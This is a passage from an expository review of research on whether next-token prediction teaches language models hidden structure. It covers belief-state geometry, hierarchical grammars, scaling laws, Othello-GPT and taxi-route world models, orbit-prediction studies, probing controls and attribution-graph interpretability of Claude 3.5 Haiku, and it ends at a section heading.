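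Other work extends the theory to how models compute beliefs and to more complicated sources. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, which combines information from different tokens, carries out a restricted form of the belief update. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on exchanges between agents form a separate belief for each agent.

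In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in text closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea altered its activations at every token in one of eight ways, which slightly changed its choice of words. These eight ways were the states of the hidden variable, arranged in a ring. The variable stayed in a state for 20 tokens on average before moving to one of the two neighbouring states. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

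A probe identified the current state from the new model's activations 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model's probabilities. The probe's estimates matched the ideal observer's beliefs only moderately (R² = 0.49). The match was nearly as good (R² = 0.41) for a model trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven, so most of it came from recognizing the states rather than from knowing their order.

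The order did appear in the new model's activations. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight states and looked for a circle among the averages. The true order fitted best out of the 2,520 possible arrangements around a ring, but it didn't fit best in either of two comparison models. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. Jerpelea didn't test whether the circle affects the model's predictions.

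Nobody knows the true hidden variables in an existing language model. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together might represent a belief. For five of the 13 candidates, treating the group as a mixture predicted the model's output better than the group's best single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. This was true of none of three random groups. One of the five seemed to track grammatical person, and altering it pushed the model's text towards the intended person. It scored 0.419 on that test, but one random group scored 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

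### How correlations can reveal a hierarchy

Belief-state theory describes what a perfect predictor has to track, but not how much data a model needs to learn to do so. The random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar simple enough for researchers to calculate that amount. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the grammar for classification, and *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) applied it to predicting the last token of a sequence.

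The grammar builds a sentence from the top down, starting with one hidden symbol from a vocabulary of v symbols. It replaces that symbol with s symbols from the level below, then replaces each of those in the same way. The symbols left after L rounds are the tokens. Every symbol has m equally likely replacements, which work like paraphrases, and no two symbols share a replacement. The possible replacements are chosen at random when the grammar is set up and then stay fixed. With L = 3, s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, a sentence has eight tokens, and there are about 67 million possible sentences.

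The seventh and eighth tokens come from the same parent symbol, so they are strongly correlated. The fifth and sixth tokens share only a grandparent with the eighth, and their correlation with it is eight times weaker because another random choice among eight replacements comes in between. The correlation between the first four tokens and the eighth is eight times weaker again.

In a small dataset, chance hides the weaker correlations. Random variation produces apparent correlations that shrink as one over the square root of the number of sentences, P. Detecting a correlation eight times weaker therefore takes 64 times as many sentences. The number needed to detect correlations at level ℓ is

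P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

| Level | Tokens correlated with the eighth | Sentences needed | Average number of tokens that could still come last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seventh | 341 | 8.7 |
| 2 | Fifth and sixth | 21,800 | 3.1 |
| 3 | First to fourth | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

These correlations also show which sequences of tokens have the same parent. Suppose that "A C" and "D B" are two replacements for one hidden symbol. The rest of the sentence depends on the symbol, not on which pair replaced it, so both pairs have the same correlations with the last token. A model can group pairs with the same correlations, and the group then stands for the hidden symbol. In English, "my neighbour" and "the old doctor" occur before many of the same words, so a learner could group them without already having the concept of a noun phrase. Treating the groups as symbols and repeating the procedure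 gives the next level of the hierarchy.

A model can therefore learn the whole hierarchy from 1.4 million sentences, about 2% of the possible ones. A model that only counted complete sentences would need all of them. But the method depends on redundancy. If m were 32, every sequence of tokens would be possible and equally likely, so there would be no correlations to learn from.

In Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments, the loss of transformers fell in steps at roughly the predicted dataset sizes. They also examined the activations of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens layer by layer. Once the dataset passed the predicted size, the relevant activations hardly changed when a hidden symbol stayed the same but a different replacement for it changed the tokens. They still changed when the symbol itself did, so the networks had learned something that stays the same across surface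 forms. Cagnetta and Wyart have not proved that training follows their grouping procedure, and real languages don't have a fixed tree with equally likely rules.

### From text statistics to scaling laws

Part of the theory can be tested on real text without knowing its hidden symbols. In collections of Shakespeare's lines and Wikipedia articles, Cagnetta and Wyart found that the correlation between characters falls roughly as the distance to the power −1.4. Detecting correlations at twice the distance should then take about seven times as much text. Models restricted to a short context stopped improving at dataset sizes consistent with this rule.

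Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used the same idea to predict how fast a model's loss falls as its dataset grows. They measured two properties of the text. Correlations between tokens n places apart fall as n^(−c), and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ) when the model sees n tokens of context. With P training tokens, a model can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2c)). Using that distance as the context length gives

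loss above the limit ∝ P^(−γ/(2c))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and c is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.265 and 0.94, which give an exponent of 0.141. Ten times as much data should therefore remove 35% of the avoidable loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. Transformers trained from scratch followed these predictions closely, although the researchers had not fitted any constant to the learning curves.

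γ was estimated from trained models because counting long contexts directly is impossible, but several types of model gave consistent values. The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, whereas current models process far more. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite work in which the loss follows a power law even though the data has no such pattern, so other mechanisms can produce scaling laws.

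The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context the data provides. Cagnetta and colleagues expect models that only count token sequences to fail at this, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast. The theory's good fit therefore suggests that transformers generalize across contexts, but it doesn't identify the variables they use.

### Rare words that come in bursts

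Word frequencies affect another kind of learning. In many texts, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed this law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up 46% of the text. The 40,000 rarest would together make up 14%, and each would appear only a few times per million words.

Rare words also tend to come in bursts. The surname of a minor character may appear 40 times in one novel and nowhere else. Storing facts about that character in the model's weights would not help it predict other books, but the earlier pages of the novel help it predict the later ones. The same is true of a symbol such as x, which stands for different things in different mathematical texts. To predict such words and symbols, a model has to infer from the context what they refer to, much as it has to infer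 which coin is in use.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) tested which properties of training data lead to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the input. This ability emerged when items came in clusters and many of them were rare, and it was stronger when an item's meaning could vary. With a Zipf-like distribution, a single model could both learn from context and store facts about items in its weights. Transformers learned from context under these conditions, but recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, did not, so whether a model learns a general method can depend on its architecture as well as its data. These properties also occur in natural data other than language, as the paper notes, so they can't by themselves explain why text has been easier to learn from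 than video.

### Low loss from shallow rules

A model can also predict fairly well without any abstraction. In the coin example, predicting from the last toss alone achieves 60% of the possible reduction in loss. Text offers many more such rules, since most of the dependence is between close neighbours. Tracking a hidden variable may therefore lower the loss only slightly, but that can be enough for a model to learn to do it. In Jerpelea's text, each token carried only 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the planted state, yet the new model learned to track it.

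The training data may also fit a shallow rule and a deeper one equally well. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Both rules produce the same question when a sentence has only one "is". *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained models on 8.5 million words of speech to children and found that the models favored questions based on word order. Children very rarely make this kind of error, although those in America have heard only about 10 to 33 million words by the age of three. The result may not apply to models trained on trillions of words, but it shows that a model can learn to predict text without learning the rule that people use.

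Sutskever has become more critical of what training produces. In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his earlier argument if the models don't yet predict well enough for that argument to apply.

### A puzzle that next-token training can miss

During ordinary training, a language model always sees the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) used a simple route-finding puzzle to show that this method, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to plan.

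The model receives a shuffled list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and has to write out the route. Suppose the links are 2→6, 6→7, 5→1, 4→3, 4→2 and 3→5, the start is 4, and the goal is 7. One route from 4 leads through 2 and 6 to 7, and the other leads through 3 and 5 to 1, so the answer is 4, 2, 6, 7. Only the choice of 2 over 3 is hard. After that, the model can ignore the goal and look up the link that leaves each number. Training always gives the model the correct 2 before it predicts the later numbers, so it can learn to look up links without learning to make the first choice.

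The average loss barely shows the problem. A model that guesses between two routes incurs a loss of 1 bit on the first step and almost none on the rest. Over a 20-step route, this averages 0.05 bits per token, but half of the model's routes lead to the wrong place.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because only one link leads to 7 and only one leads to 6. Models trained to write the route in reverse succeeded, so the architecture can represent a solution. A perfect predictor would get the first step right, so the failure doesn't refute belief-state theory. But it weakens any inference from that theory to real models, because training didn't produce a perfect predictor even for the kind of puzzle the models were trained on.

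Changing the objective can solve the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models to predict the whole route from the puzzle alone, without seeing the correct earlier steps. The easiest token is then the one just before the goal, so the model can start there and work backwards. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) instead trained a model by masked prediction. This model solved the puzzle 100% of the time, while standard training reached about 50%, no better than guessing between two routes.

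Multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens at each position, is a compromise between these methods and the standard objective. According to Shai and colleagues, a perfect multi-token predictor needs the same belief states as a perfect next-token predictor. Any benefit would therefore come from making those states easier to learn or arranging them differently across the layers.

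Changing the data can work too. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted information about a later point on the route into the training examples, and models trained with standard next-token prediction could then solve longer puzzles. The order in which information appears in a text can therefore determine whether a model learns the structure behind it.

### Did people already do the abstracting?

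LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that language is already partly abstract. If so, models may not have to discover abstractions, but only copy the ones people have put into words. When someone writes that a glass fell because the table tilted, the sentence already divides the scene into objects, events and a cause. A model trained on video would have to find these for itself.

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine (2025) considers whether the success of language models is evidence about how the human mind works. Scientists tend to trust simple theories that explain a great deal, so a simple training algorithm that produces humanlike abilities may be the right model of the mind. But if the models copied those abilities from text that people wrote, the resemblance is little evidence of whether the algorithm could have produced them from experience of the world.

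Plato's prisoners see only shadows on the wall of a cave. *The cave allegory revisited* places GPT in a deeper cave, where it can hear the prisoners talk but can't see the shadows. On the copying view, this limitation is also an advantage, because the prisoners have already worked out which shadows belong together.

Next-token prediction can discover structure that nobody has described in words, contrary to the strongest form of the copying view. The transformer learned beliefs about the hidden states of Mess3 even though nobody had described those states. Jerpelea's experiment contains both copying and discovery. The eight states were based on features that the writing model had learned from ordinary text, and even a model trained on unaltered text could recognize them better than chance. But the experimenter chose the order of the ring, and only the model trained on text with that order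 represented it.

Text omits so much unpredictable detail that the causes people care about make up a larger share of it than of sensory data. Mess3 also has only three tokens and no detail unrelated to its hidden states, so the experiment can't show that next-token prediction would find the objects in a stream of noisy pixels.

Most experiments on ordinary text can't show whether a model discovered an abstraction or copied it, because people have already written about nearly everything researchers might look for in a model. A better test would use sequences, such as lists of moves from a board game, that follow rules the researchers know but never state in the training data.

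## Do models trained on sequences from a known world recover its rules?

Researchers can test this with a small world whose rules they know. They generate sequences from it, train a model to predict the next token, and compare the model's activations with the world's true state at each step. In a board game, the sequence is a list of moves and the state is the arrangement of pieces. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model, in the sense used in such experiments, as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct this state.

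An experiment of this kind can support three conclusions. The first is that a probe can decode the world's state from the model's activations. The second is that the model uses this state, because changing it inside the model changes the predictions. The third is that the model applies the world's rules to new tasks. One conclusion can hold for a model when another doesn't, and results that seem to conflict are often about different conclusions.

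### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, wrote each game as a list of at most 60 squares and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next square. The model's input did not include the board or the rules, or show which squares are neighbours.

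The main version of the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. When players choose at random, only the rules make one square more likely than another. If ten squares are legal, a model that can identify them has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the next move, compared with log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits for guessing among all 60 playable squares. Ruling out occupied squares accounts for part of this reduction, but the rest depends on the current colours of the discs, which the list of moves doesn't contain.

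On new games, the trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, versus about 25% on the untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a probe may have worked out the board state on its own instead of finding it in the model.

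### From black and white to mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy at the best layer was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

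The labels "black" and "white" contain the same information as "mine" and "theirs" if one knows whose turn it is. If a direction in the activations is positive for "mine" and negative for "theirs", a positive value means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply this value by another that marks the turn, which a linear probe can't do. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could, so it was probably doing this multiplication itself. Colours are of little use for predicting legal moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs".

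A probe can also get many squares right without tracking captures, since some discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with predictions that assume no disc ever changes colour, and concluded that the evidence for a world model is strongest with the relative labels. The list of moves doesn't mark skipped turns, but the model still predicted a legal move in 98.67% of positions after one, compared with 99.94% overall.

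The result holds for more than one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned highly similar features of the board.

### Changing the board inside the model

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They repeated the change in each later layer because the original board state otherwise tended to reappear. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's top N predictions and counted every missing or illegal move as an error. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations.

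| Change to one square | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| New state, possible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| New state, impossible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards are the strongest evidence. No legal game leads to them, so they never appeared in training and the model can't have memorized which moves follow. It must have applied something like the rule for legal moves.

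The model doesn't rely only on the board to predict moves, though. From about the 30th move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Changing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the model had more than one method available.

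### Different sequences, same state

The board isn't written in the input, but it affects the output. To count as an abstraction in the strict sense, it should also stay the same across surface forms. If two different games lead to the same board, a model that represents the board should predict the same moves for both.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this requirement into two tests for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, given two sequences that lead to different states, the model finds continuations that are possible after only one of them. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability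 above a threshold, usually 1%.

These tests are needed because a model can predict legal moves without knowing the state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh can make an illegal prediction only if some column is full. If every number of discs from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely in each column, no column is full in

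(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

of positions. The model therefore looks nearly perfect, although it knows nothing about the board. The legal moves for a column with 10 discs and a column with 20 are the same until 980 more discs have gone into each, so a test has to look that far ahead to tell them apart.

The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests. As far as these tests can show, its representation of the board meets all three parts of the definition of an abstraction. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did poorly and failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. Li and colleagues' probes had found a representation of the board in this version too, though their lowest error rate was 9.4%.

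### A street map from taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between the places where real taxi passengers got in and out. Each sequence gives the start and the destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model learned from the shortest routes and another from random ones. For new pairs of places, at least 96% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

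| | Shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid next turns | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Current intersection decoded by a linear probe | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

A detour replaces the turn the model chose with another legal one, and the model has to continue from there. The shortest-route model almost always failed when one turn in ten was a detour. A probe could usually decode the model's location, but the model had not learned to reach the destination from places off the shortest route.

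Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-route model from 6,400 of its routes. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a street only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. For comparison, they took routes from the true map and added errors at the model's rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were more than occasional errors on a correct map.

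These results bear on LeCun's claim about redundancy. The start and destination almost fully determine the shortest route, so its directions are highly redundant for anyone who knows the map. Random routes are much less predictable, yet the model trained on them learned more about the streets. They cover more of the ways to pass through each intersection, and a model can't predict them just by heading towards the destination. The random-route model also had nearly 40 times as many training tokens, which could account for some of the difference. But a third model, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route model, yet its compression score was even lower, at 0.05.

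Some of the incoherence in the original study's map came from stopping training early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random routes for six passes instead of one. Their standard next-token model reached a compression score of 0.65 and produced valid routes 85% of the time when detours occurred at 75% of turns.

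Teoh and colleagues also changed the objective. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so it doesn't have to summarize the past in one place. Their method, NextLat, adds a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. These predictions can be accurate only if the current activations already contain what matters for the future. With NextLat, the compression score rose to 0.71, the share of valid routes under detours rose to 95%, and the reconstructed map had fewer false streets, most of them short. Multi-token prediction also reached 95% under detours, but its compression score stayed at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports further gains on the taxi task from combining multi-token prediction with an additional loss on the model's representations.

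### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems other than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter model to predict each next position. Its predictions for new systems were almost exact, with an R² above 0.9999.

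They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our solar system, the model received the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

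But the comparison model had an advantage. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate. The positions therefore contain little information about m₁, even though the force is proportional to it. This might explain errors in the size of the force, but not why the formula leaves out distance.

The same study tested Othello more generally. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small set of labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that reach the same board. They repeated this with many random labellings. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one without this training scored 0.708. The training had not made the transformer more likely to give the same label to games that reach the same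 board.

Instead, the models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. In the belief-state experiments, by contrast, transformers distinguished states that have the same next-token prediction. Both results can hold because a model's activations can contain a distinction that has little influence on how the model generalizes after fine-tuning.

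Architecture affected the results in a simpler world, where a marker moves left or right along a line of up to five positions. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.483 on a measure of whether a model treats equal states alike. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, scored 0.782. The difference fits Teoh and colleagues' argument that transformers have no built-in pressure to summarize the past.

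### Kepler or Newton

Two replies from 2026 give different explanations for the missing law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to choices in the training setup in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, with a random initial representation. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the bins' true positions only roughly (R² = 0.86), and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate positions, the model can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

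Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from step to step, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. To make the model correct such errors, they added noise to the training inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, the model predicted orbits better than the best model with tokens.

It still did not represent the force precisely. With 100 past positions to draw on, the model's activations contained the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (R² ≈ 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let the model see only the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

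next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so a model that predicts the planet's next position well from two earlier ones has nearly calculated the force.

The model with the longer context predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The more accurate model therefore used Kepler's description rather than Newton's. The ellipse also has some features of an abstraction, since its dimensions are not in the input and stay constant throughout the orbit. The experiment was simpler than the original, with one planet per system and the same strength of gravity in every system, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass.

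In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the original model did encode the force and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the experiment and trained a linear probe on the model's activations without changing the model. On 50 sets of solar systems outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.05 after full fine-tuning and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. The formula fitted to the activation probe's predictions contained Newton's 1/r² and an extra term.

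In this replication, the fine-tuning examples all had the same star mass, while the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Fine-tuning left the model with less information about speed and distance, apparently because it could fit such narrow data without that information. This explanation is less convincing for the five wrong formulas, which came from a model fine-tuned on 10,000 solar systems.

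Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested models that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the supernova's energy, but full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the models learned the new task from scratch.

They justify linear probes by deriving a bound under which a probe should be able to approximately read related quantities, such as force, from a model that predicts motion accurately. If so, decoding the force shows little more than that the model predicts well. It doesn't show that the model could use the force for anything else.

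Researchers can also build more physics into the model. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts generic sequence models with a graph network that represents each body and the forces between pairs of bodies. This structure made Newton's law recoverable, but the network had less to learn because its designers had already built in the idea that bodies act on each other in pairs.

### What each study establishes

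| Study | Can a probe decode the state? | Does the model use it? | Do the rules carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello (Li and colleagues) | Yes, with a nonlinear probe | Yes | Not tested |
| Othello (Nanda and colleagues) | Yes, with a linear probe | Yes | Not tested |
| Taxi routes (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) | Yes, the current intersection | Not tested directly | To detours only, and mostly with random routes |
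| Othello (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) | Not tested | Not tested | Weakly |
| Orbits (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Orbits (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, the force or the ellipse | Not tested | Not tested |
| Orbits (Internò and colleagues) | Yes, the force | Not tested | No, after full fine-tuning |

Most of the positive results come from the first two columns, and most of the negative ones come from the last. Internò and colleagues' replication has both, since the force could be decoded before fine-tuning but the fine-tuned model still got it wrong. Neither reply tested whether changing the decoded force inside the model would change the predicted orbit, so the orbit studies have no counterpart to the Othello interventions.

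*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Othello. The interventions show that training produced a representation of the board and that the model uses it to predict moves, but this is different from being able to discover new rules. For example, a player can learn where discs may go without learning to count them.

Counting discs was one of the new tasks in the 2025 study. The researchers fine-tuned recurrent networks, transformers and other models to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board, and on similar tasks about its halves and edges. Models that had scored better with the random labels generally learned these tasks better. The Othello models in that study may also have learned the game less well than Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. The study reports that about 90% of their top predictions were legal moves in one place and nearly 100% in another,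 compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. Running the interventions and the new tasks on the same model would be a fairer test of whether a board representation that the model uses also helps it learn new tasks.

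## What do studies of language models' internals find?

For Othello, researchers could compare a model's activations with the true board. They can't do this for natural text, because nobody has listed the hidden variables behind a newspaper article. Instead, they have to guess which properties a language model might represent, or use a method that suggests candidates, and then test whether the activations contain each property and whether the model uses it.

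### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe is a weighted sum. If h is the list of activations at one position in one layer, the probe computes

score = w·h + b

Researchers adjust the probe's weights w and constant b on labelled examples until its score predicts the label, such as a word's part of speech. Then they test it on new sentences.

Even a linear probe, simple as it is, can learn a lot on its own. With 4,096 activations, it can fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples. Testing on new sentences keeps it from succeeding by memorizing examples, but it can still succeed by memorizing words, since most of the test words also appeared in training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", whose activations a probe could learn to label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

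Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and relabel all the sentences accordingly. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so any success in predicting them should come from the probe. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

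selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only five points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Control tasks also have problems. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the control task trivial, and that a pure memorizer would do best on it. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests showed the opposite. This may be because activations that clearly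 identify a word help with any task that depends only on the word, including one with random labels.

A control therefore has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels, so they had detected more than position.

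### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models. The predicted coordinates formed a recognizable map of the world, although the models had learned from text.

Part of that map may come from simple word statistics, since nearby cities tend to appear in the same texts. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 paper on this, *Language encodes geographical information*. The researchers also trained the probe on true coordinates, so they supplied the axes of the map. The result is good evidence that the activations contain information about location, but not that the models use it.

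Researchers have to change a model's activations to test whether the model uses the information in them, as they did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Such interventions are also the most informative part of recent work on natural text.

### Shared features across languages

A probe can find only what researchers look for. Sparse dictionary learning instead breaks activations down into parts without labels. A model may represent far more concepts than it has activations in a layer, with each concept as a direction and only a few active at a time. The method therefore approximates an activation as

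h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and almost all of the strengths f are zero. Training finds features that reconstruct the activations well with only a few active at a time. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used about 30 million such features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that uses these features to imitate the original's calculations. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to which others, from the input to the predicted token, and mapped these connections in an attribution graph. Each connection is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested the important ones by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself.

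Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the graphs for all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to a feature for largeness, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a word for "little" instead of "big" in each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku relied more on language-independent features than a smaller, less capable model did.

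The shared features nearly meet the strict definition of an abstraction, because they stay the same when the surface form changes and they affect the output. But the prompts contained a word for "small" and a request for its opposite, so only the intermediate idea of largeness was missing from the input.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic says researchers found that Claude planned ahead when writing a line of verse. Next-token prediction rewards a model for one token at a time, so a model might write a line without preparing for its end, and the researchers had set out to show that Claude did this.

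Researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Claude then ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", Claude usually wrote a line that led to "green", although that word doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

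One would expect this if a model represents information that will help it predict later tokens, as the transformers trained on hidden Markov models did. A rhyme eight words away limits which words can sensibly come next, so information about the end of the line helps predict its middle.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a successful graph covers only a fraction of the model's calculation. The replacement model can also reach the same answer in a different way from the original model, which is why they needed the interventions. The method works best on short prompts and doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens the model attends to. The published examples therefore show that shared features and planning can occur in this model, but not how often they do.

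### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

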